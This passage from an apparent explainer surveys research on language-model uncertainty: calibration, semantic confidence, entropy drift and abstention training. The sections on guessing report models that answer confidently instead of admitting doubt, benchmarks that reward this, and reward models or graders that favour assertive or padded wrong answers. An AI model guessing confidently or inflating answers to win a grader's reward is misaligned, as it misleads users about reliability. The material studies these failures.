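If accuracy averages 0.8 for ten-token answers and 0.6 for forty-token answers, this last term raises the longer answer's uncertainty by 0.2 relative to the shorter one's. This restores the part of the length effect that reflects real errors.

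They tested the method on eight translation datasets, one-sentence news summaries and school mathematics problems, with three models of eight or nine billion parameters. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, assumes that someone discards the most uncertain outputs first and looks at the quality of the rest. It is 0 if the score does no better than discarding at random and 1 if it orders the outputs perfectly. For Llama translating from Czech, the best ratio rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on one common measure of translation quality. The average gains varied by task:

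| Uncertainty score | Translation | News summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average token entropy | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among sampled outputs | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In the mathematics column, sequence probability has the strongest length bias but gains nothing from the correction. This is probably because longer solutions to these problems are more often wrong, so a score that gives long outputs lower confidence is already biased in the right direction. Perplexity is biased in the wrong direction and gains 0.09. The last row gains little because agreement among samples hardly depends on length. For translations from Finnish, the correction made little or no difference with any of the three models.

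The method requires a straight-line relationship and advance knowledge of whether quality changes with length. It also corrects only for length. In the earlier table, the sentence with the doubtful year and the one with the near-certain year both have ten tokens, so the correction would subtract the same amount from each and leave them in the wrong order.

### Calibrated one token ahead, but not hundreds

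The problem so far has been how to combine token probabilities, assuming the probabilities are sound. But a model can predict the next token well and still go wrong over a long stretch of text. Next-token prediction is usually tested with human writing as the preceding text, but when a model generates an answer, more and more of the preceding text is its own. If it picks an odd token, that token becomes part of the input for every later one.

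Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed a way to measure this. It compares two averages of $-\log \hat{p}$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \hat{p}}\left[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{y})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat{p}(y)\right]$$

The left side is the model's entropy, an average over text that the model $\hat{p}$ generates. The right side is its log loss, an average over human text ($p^*$). The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. If entropy is higher than log loss, the model spreads its probability too widely and its text tends to become incoherent. If entropy is lower, the text tends to become repetitive. The definition doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so an entropy-calibrated model can still be wrong about the museum.

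Braverman and colleagues found that entropy drifted upward in all four models they measured. The best known was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year. On human text its perplexity was 23.7, which means, roughly, that it was choosing among 24 equally plausible words at each step. By the 700th word of its own text, the equivalent number was 61.2. (OpenAI had not released its test data, so Braverman and colleagues used New York Times articles as the human text.)

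They also proved that good next-token prediction does not rule this out. One of their examples is a model that writes like a human but has a small chance at each word, say one in a thousand, of switching permanently to random words. This barely affects how well the model predicts human text, because its probability for each real word is only about 0.1% too low. But when the model generates its own text, the chance that it has switched to random words is 1% after ten words and 63% after a thousand.

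*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether larger models still have this problem. It used base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of existing text, from four families and with about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, short stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly at later token positions, while the entropy of the generated text rose.

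For the two kinds of prose, larger models were only slightly better calibrated. Calibration error shrank as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have an error only 11% smaller. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size would halve the error. The newer model families improved somewhat more with size on prose, with an exponent of around −0.13.

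Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare words. However much text a model trains on, some words and ideas will appear in it only once, and if the model later produces one of these, it can disrupt the text that follows. Using a simplified version of this process, they calculate that the chance of producing such a token falls very slowly with more data when a few words are common and a great many are rare, as in ordinary prose. For code, which has fewer rare items, the calculation predicts an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. They acknowledge that three datasets are a small number for testing the theory.

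These models can still produce long, coherent text because there are ways to reduce entropy. One is to lower the temperature, which shifts probability toward the tokens that are already most likely. Another is instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests. Cao and colleagues found that both reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text, which means the model covers less of the variety in what people write. They also proved that it is possible in principle to reduce entropy without raising log loss. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy its continuations would have. It is impractical to run because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every word in the vocabulary.

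This drift affects long texts, not ten-word answers. The GPT-2 figure comes from the 700th word, and in theory an accurate model's entropy starts close to its log loss and departs from it only as the text grows. Drift therefore can't explain the gap between 0.45 and 0.91 in the Marley example, which comes entirely from averaging. An Overview of 283 words is long enough for some drift, but the model behind it has been trained further after the base stage and has retrieved pages in its input. Neither study measured drift under those conditions. In the largest instruction-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested, entropy was too low rather than too high, which by their definition makes those models overconfident.

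## Whether a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right

A sequence probability depends on both the model's confidence in a fact and the number of ways it might phrase that fact. Researchers can separate the two by asking the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. The share of samples that give the most common answer is the model's semantic confidence.

### Counting answers by meaning

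*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measures a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question. The sampling is done at temperature 1, so the model draws each token in proportion to its probability. A second language model then reduces each answer to its core, so that "It opened in 1986" becomes "1986", and groups the answers that agree. For most of the mathematics answers, simple text matching is enough. The largest group counts as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 is the model's confidence.

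With invented counts, 50 answers to the question about the Marley museum might look like this:

| Meaning | Wordings | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | "1986" (14), "It opened in 1986" (9), "Marley's home became a museum in 1986" (4) | 27 |
| 1987 | "1987" (11), "It opened in 1987" (8) | 19 |
| 1985 | "1985" (3) | 3 |
| No year | "After his death" (1) | 1 |

The semantic confidence for the answer 1986 is 27/50, or 0.54, although the most common exact wording makes up only 28% of the samples. The 0.54 estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.07. A search engine that sampled one answer and displayed it would show 1987 in 38% of cases.

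The confidence scores depend on the temperature. At temperature 0 the system always picks the most probable token, so all 50 answers would normally be identical and every question would get a confidence of 1. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticize current methods for fixing the temperature by rule of thumb. They also say that earlier work on semantic confidence mostly measured discrimination and neglected calibration.

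Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in more than 650 evaluations. Their models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). The researchers asked the models to answer in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence or, in mathematics only, with written reasoning. They used a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, which is interpreted in much the same way as the ordinary version.

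Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On competition mathematics, for instance, the base version of Qwen3 8B had a calibration error of 0.017 for short answers and 0.031 for sentences. The sentence test was fair because the examples in the prompt varied in sentence structure to encourage different phrasings.

Larger base models were no better calibrated than small ones. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, a small model that gets 5% of SimpleQA questions right is calibrated if its most common answer to a question usually makes up about 5% of its samples.

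### Why next-token training might produce calibrated answers

Pretraining rewards a base model only for giving high probability to the next token of real text, not directly for being calibrated about the meanings of its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that this calibration emerges anyway, because a miscalibrated model would be missing an easy way to predict text better.

Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers share a meaning, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The training loss on a correct answer $y$ to question $x$ is the negative logarithm of its probability, which splits into two parts:

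$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log \pi(k \mid x) - \log p(y \mid k, x)$$

Here $k$ is the meaning of $y$, and $\pi(k \mid x)$ is the total probability of all strings with that meaning. The last term is the loss from the particular wording. If we lump the less common answers together, the first part averages

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowers the probability of every string in the top group by the same factor, so that the group's total falls to 60%, the average becomes $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.673$. The wording term stays the same because the strings within each group keep their relative probabilities. The model now predicts text slightly better without learning any new facts.

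Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. The adjustment can depend on the confidence level, but it must raise or lower the probabilities of all the wordings of the top answer together. The proof works for any rule for grouping answers, so it doesn't depend on how long an answer is.

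The rest of the argument is conjecture with partial support. It assumes that pretraining finds every such improvement that the model can easily learn. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker claim, that training a network slightly larger than needed to represent the adjustments leaves nothing to gain from making them.

The adjustment must also be easy to learn, which isn't obvious for a system that writes one token at a time. To make the answer "1986" less likely, a model may have to change the probabilities of its opening words, before it has written any year. To do that, it needs some estimate at the start of how the answer will turn out. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has such estimates at every token, a small circuit can turn them into the right adjustment. Their proof shows that the adjustment is simple to express, but not that a model will learn it in training.

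They tested the full theory with five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. For each model and each style of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict the spread of the model's final answers directly from the question. This required the model's answers but not the correct ones. Where the add-on predicted the spread well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly when the model wrote out its reasoning, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences. The results fit the theory, though they cover only 15 related cases on one dataset.

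Even if the theory is right, it ties a model's confidence to the text it learned from, which may be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most pages in the training data gave 1987 for the Marley museum, a base model might give 1987 with high semantic confidence, and sampling more answers would not reveal the error.

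### What post-training and reasoning change

The argument depends on the loss used in pretraining, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, uses the same kind of loss. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models rate higher, uses a different kind, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, though it doesn't rule it out.

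Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With answers in full sentences, the preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

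Many of the other post-trained models in the study were also miscalibrated, usually in the direction of overconfidence. For Qwen3 8B on competition mathematics, the calibration errors were:

| Style of answer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Word or number | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Written reasoning | 0.203 | 0.126 |

An error of 0.947 means that the model gave almost the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. I would not rely much on this number, because Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when asked for one word. The researchers discarded those responses, so the remaining short answers may be unrepresentative.

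Other work also finds that post-training harms calibration, but it is less clear which stage is responsible. *BaseCal* (2026) reports overconfidence after both instruction tuning and training on human feedback, so supervised fine-tuning may not always be as harmless as it was for Mistral 7B. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models, with or without the chat format. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for correct answers alone does not depend on the model's confidence, which probably contributes to the poor calibration.

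Written reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a school problem reach 42 and the other 20 reach various wrong numbers. The semantic confidence is 0.60, yet on problems like this the most common answer is almost always right. The poor calibration fits the theory, since a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems.

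### Agreement among long answers

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), Müller, Popovič and colleagues tested newer models on science and mathematics questions in two experiments. In one, up to 20 models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers used the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. This avoids the problems of sequence probability, because a one-letter answer has no alternative wordings.

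Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, whether or not it is right. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. Recalibration can correct overconfidence, but it can't fix polarization because the probabilities are nearly all the same. A low expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide polarization.

The probabilities mostly did not collapse in Mistral's own instruction-tuned models. The preference-trained version of Mistral 7B in the Apple study was badly calibrated, however, so the training method may matter more than the base model. Among reasoning models, the probabilities collapsed in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, but stayed spread out in Qwen3 and in the DeepSeek-R1 models, which compared several options in their written reasoning. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences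 in training explain this, but could not test it because the companies disclose too little about how they trained the models.

In the other experiment, 12 post-trained models produced 685,000 long responses. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared four ways of scoring the same responses:

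| Method | How it gets a confidence score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for the probability that its answer is right | Mostly a few high values, with little relation to accuracy |
| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true or false and reads the token probability of "true" | Often near 0 or 1, with little relation to accuracy |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Scores each token against alternatives that would change the meaning, then multiplies the scores | Close to zero for long answers, right or wrong |
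| Answer consistency | Samples ten responses and counts how many reach the same conclusion | Higher agreement went with higher accuracy |

The third method fails on long answers for the same reason sequence probability does. Answer consistency is similar to semantic confidence, but it scores every response, not just the most common answer. If seven of ten solutions reach 12 metres per second, each of those seven scores 0.7, and a solution that reaches a number no other solution reaches scores 0.1.

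Sampling the same models repeatedly therefore gave a useful signal of uncertainty, even though their stated confidence was mostly useless. A reader who sees only one response does not get that signal.

Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of the Apple result to longer reasoning. But Nakkiran and colleagues had found that reasoning made calibration poor, and that many post-trained models were overconfident even when measured by semantic confidence. Differences in what the two studies measured may partly explain the conflict. One of the main comparisons in Müller and colleagues' study uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if accuracy is always 20 points below confidence. But they also report calibration plots with good alignment, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the conflict.

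The questions differed too. In the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, and these yes-or-no judgements account for 595,000 of the 685,000 responses. Ten responses to a yes-or-no question can vary much less than ten responses to a question about the year a museum opened. The other 90,000 responses were to arithmetic problems, which are closer to open questions.

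Agreement among sampled answers can also mislead. Müller and colleagues note that the model may make the same mistake every time, the question may have several valid readings, or the grouping step may merge different answers or split equivalent ones. They saw no sign that any of these was a systematic problem in their tests. In a search summary, though, all ten samples might repeat an error from the same retrieved page. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, which is a serious drawback for a search engine.

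### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model for a confidence figure takes much less computation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study with a preregistered analysis plan, asked 11 models to attach probabilities to their answers on six question sets. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

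That nine-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. For three of the models, the percentage of correct answers and the average stated confidence were:

| Test | GPT-4o: right / stated | Claude Sonnet 4: right / stated | o3: right / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 36 / 86 | 45 / 71 | 97 / 82 |
| Judging a supplied answer | 52 / 76 | 52 / 96 | 52 / 54 |
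| True-or-false trivia | 85 / 93 | 84 / 92 | 86 / 83 |
| Reading questions from the SAT | 93 / 79 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 76 |
| Science trivia | 97 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 98 / 83 |

Models were overconfident on tests that were hard for them and underconfident on tests that were easy. The logic puzzles were hard for GPT-4o but easy for o3, so GPT-4o was overconfident on them and o3 was underconfident. Only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, so those figures are less precise. In the second row, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them wrong, and told the models that the answers were their own. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%.

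Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. A typical question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks the model to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is correct to within a certain number of years. Official life tables provide the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, models averaged 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, they averaged 80.5% confidence, and the true probability was 92.0%.

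Confidence fell as questions got harder, but not by enough. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without a general tendency to exaggerate, because an estimate that adjusts only partly for difficulty will be too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. In search summaries, this means confidence is most inflated on the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

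The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average correlation between stated confidence and true probability of 0.94, compared with 0.48. Memorised life tables may explain some of this gap, since three of the five reasoning models showed strong evidence of having drawn on them in 50% to 72% of their responses. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such evidence in only one response and still had a calibration error of just 0.04.

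Stated confidence figures are coarse even when they are fairly accurate. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and reasoning models did so in 61%. The study also left out 54 responses with hedges that an ordinary reader would notice, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the researchers had not planned how to score them.

Other tests show similar problems. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks. Every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by more on the hard tasks, where the average gap ranged from 20 to 63 percentage points. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) asked 15 leading models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus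 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score at 0.103, but several models did worse than calibrated random guessing, despite reasonable accuracy.

Müller and colleagues found almost no relation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, but Michael and colleagues found a strong positive one. Michael and colleagues included several large commercial models and, on most tests, asked for the probabilities together with the answer. Müller and colleagues used open-weight models and asked for confidence only after a long response. Either difference might have affected the results, but neither study isolates its effect.

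Doing badly on a task does not necessarily lower a chatbot's estimate of how it did. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study led by Trent Cash of Carnegie Mellon University that asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after a task. People were overconfident beforehand but partly corrected themselves afterwards. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had got more than 14 right. The researchers collected the data over two years, and the models they tested are now old.

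Training aimed at stated confidence can improve it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a fine-tuning stage before five existing training methods and improved calibration and discrimination without reducing accuracy. The poor results above therefore partly reflect what developers train for.

### Answers without a single meaning

Models can remain well calibrated when they word an answer at greater length. The base models in the Apple study were about as well calibrated when answering in sentences as in single words, and in Müller and colleagues' tests, agreement remained informative for responses of thousands of tokens. But every response in these tests, however long, had one final answer that the researchers could extract and check.

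A search summary often has no such answer. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected contained about 13 claims each. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of matching the same claim in another sample, independently of the rest. The chance that all 13 match is then $0.9^{13}$, or about 25%. If grouping by meaning requires every claim to match, semantic confidence will fall as a summary gets longer, much as sequence probability does. If it requires only the main answer to match, the score will not cover the other 12 claims. Such a summary therefore needs a separate confidence estimate for each claim.

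## Why training rewards a confident answer over an admission of doubt

A model may have a usable signal of doubt and still never express it if its training did not reward doing so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring language models fails to reward expressions of doubt. The paper, three of whose four researchers worked at OpenAI, compares models to students taking an exam in which wrong answers carry no penalty, a blank earns nothing and a guess might be right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to respond only if it knew, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts.

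### Facts a model could not have learned

Some wrong answers arise before anyone scores the model's output. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in a model's training text appear exactly once. Using a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, we can estimate that about 20% of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. Names don't predict dates, so a base model can only guess these birthdays, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong.

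Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for any training method. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of facts that appear once, $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is a mild measure of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If $s$ is 0.20, $N$ is 100 million and $\delta$ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of such questions wrong. The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but the text can include any number of "I don't know" answers.

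A model can avoid this bound by declining to answer, which makes $\delta$ large. Post-training could teach it to decline, and the second half of the argument is about why this has not fully succeeded.

### A guess costs nothing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a model that gives 1987 only a 2% chance of being right still maximizes its expected score by answering 1987 if it gives no other answer a higher chance.

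This can put a less reliable model on top. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in Nature, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last column subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
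| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse their order. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison was not due to less knowledge.

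The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above some chosen threshold $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version prints it as 2, which is a slip.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 90% chance earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so the model should give it. Other penalties move the threshold:

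| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score at 60% | Average score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0 |

Examiners have long used penalties for wrong answers, and the American SAT once had them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the stakes, and it can't adjust to them unless they are specified.

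They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, along with a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the precaution cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. When the question stated the scoring rule, the precaution raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the models chose between their two answers instead of abstaining.

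Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough, though. At penalties of 3 and 9, without the precaution, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. To use the formula to decide whether to answer, a model still has to estimate $p$.

### What the benchmarks reward

To find out how common the no-penalty rule is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), MATH, SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A score of 3 or 4 means the reply doesn't help the user, while 5 or 6 means it is fair but has problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a fluent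 answer containing falsehoods.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the objection is weaker for some of them. A failed software repair, for example, is often harmless because a test catches it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, said when introducing its own benchmark that an attempt that might not work can be useful in coding, but a model should never make up a fact.

The survey describes tests, which developers don't necessarily train on. The proposed link to training is that developers use these scores to choose data, algorithms and model versions. This is plausible, but the survey does not measure it. On this account, adding a few more hallucination benchmarks would not help much as long as the headline scores still favour guessing. Giving the model a search engine would not help much either, because a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention when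 the search finds nothing clear.

### Answering and sounding sure

The scoring argument explains why a model would answer, but it explains little about tone. A grader who checks only the year gives the same mark to "1987", "probably 1987" and "1987, without question". A penalty for errors would not change the tone either. If the penalty made answering worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right, the model could still word a 76% answer and a 99% answer identically.

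Preference training affects how a model words its answers because it compares whole answers. The comparison sometimes uses a reward model, which is trained to predict people's choices. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. They also offered preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured responses that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality.

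Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. If a developer used such a grader to supply rewards, a model could get a higher reward by adding plausible detail to a doubtful answer.

Preference training has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models learn from their training text. A model can become more accurate in this respect and more assertive at the same time.

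The two incentives need different fixes. Penalising wrong answers could produce a model that declines more often but still states every remaining answer without qualification. Rewarding careful wording without penalising errors might produce a model that tries to answer every question and adds "probably" to many of its answers.

### How often current models guess

If the usual scoring made guessing unavoidable, all leading models should do it about equally often, since their developers compete on much the same benchmarks. They don't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test from Artificial Analysis with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate":

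$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The firm published these rates in autumn 2026, the first in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November) and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October):

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
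|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A strong model therefore does not have to guess often. Developers can evidently train models to guess less, even though most benchmarks reward guessing. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, may also matter. On the benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort.

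The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% without a full answer. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57% (12 out of 21), nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

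A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and knows it. The net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and the model should answer everything. All its misses would then be wrong answers rather than abstentions, and its hallucination rate would be 100%. To lower the rate without giving up right answers, a model has to recognise which questions it will get wrong, so the rate depends on discrimination as well as willingness to abstain.

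A model can get a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis page gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

The test also measures recall, whereas an AI Overview draws on retrieved pages. Neither Carbon nor Argon is the Gemini version that handles the hardest Overview questions. The low Gemini rates therefore don't show how often Overviews guess.

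### A signal that arrives too late

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) examines the internals of ten smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to see whether they answer because they lack any sign that they shouldn't. The models received a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

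Before each model wrote anything, the researchers compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions they could not answer. The scores still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

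Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each model's components. Those that promoted answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier that read these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model. These results locate the failure in how the models use their information, but they don't show that benchmark scoring caused it. A question with no answer may also be easier to recognise than an ordinary one that the model is about to get wrong.

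### Training models to abstain

Changing the reward tests the incentive argument more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.3. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 65%.

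| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | none |
| Original model, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| After training | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Offering the option to abstain changed little on its own. Training with a reward of 0.3 points for abstaining removed about two thirds of the original model's wrong answers, but also more than a quarter of its right ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The reward was also hard to set. With the same reward, a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, stopped answering altogether.

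On open-ended mathematics problems, rewarding abstention had almost no effect at first, because the original Granite model said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, an October 2026 study by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, explains why such rare abstention matters. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to a question and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. Suppose a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, which is the penalty rule from above on a different scale. If all the responses are answers, raising $t$ lowers every score equally, so the differences between them stay the same. Raising $t$ therefore changes what the model learns only when at least one response is an abstention.

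Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with this rule and tested it on 2,000 trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%. They also left the original model alone and trained a separate copy to judge its answers, showing an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. Per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds, their figures work out as follows:

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
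|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Model trained with the penalty | 22 | 6 | 72 |
| Original model with a separate judge | 26 | 4 | 69 |

Training the model removed 28 wrong answers but also 24 right ones. This was the best of four training variants, though the differences between variants were not consistent across repeated runs. The separate judge removed more wrong answers and lost fewer right ones. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained one version of the model with the penalty and another with a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. When they scored both with the penalty, the version trained with it averaged +0.03 points per trivia question and the version trained on the plain reward averaged −0.13. This is good evidence that the reward rule affects how much a model guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

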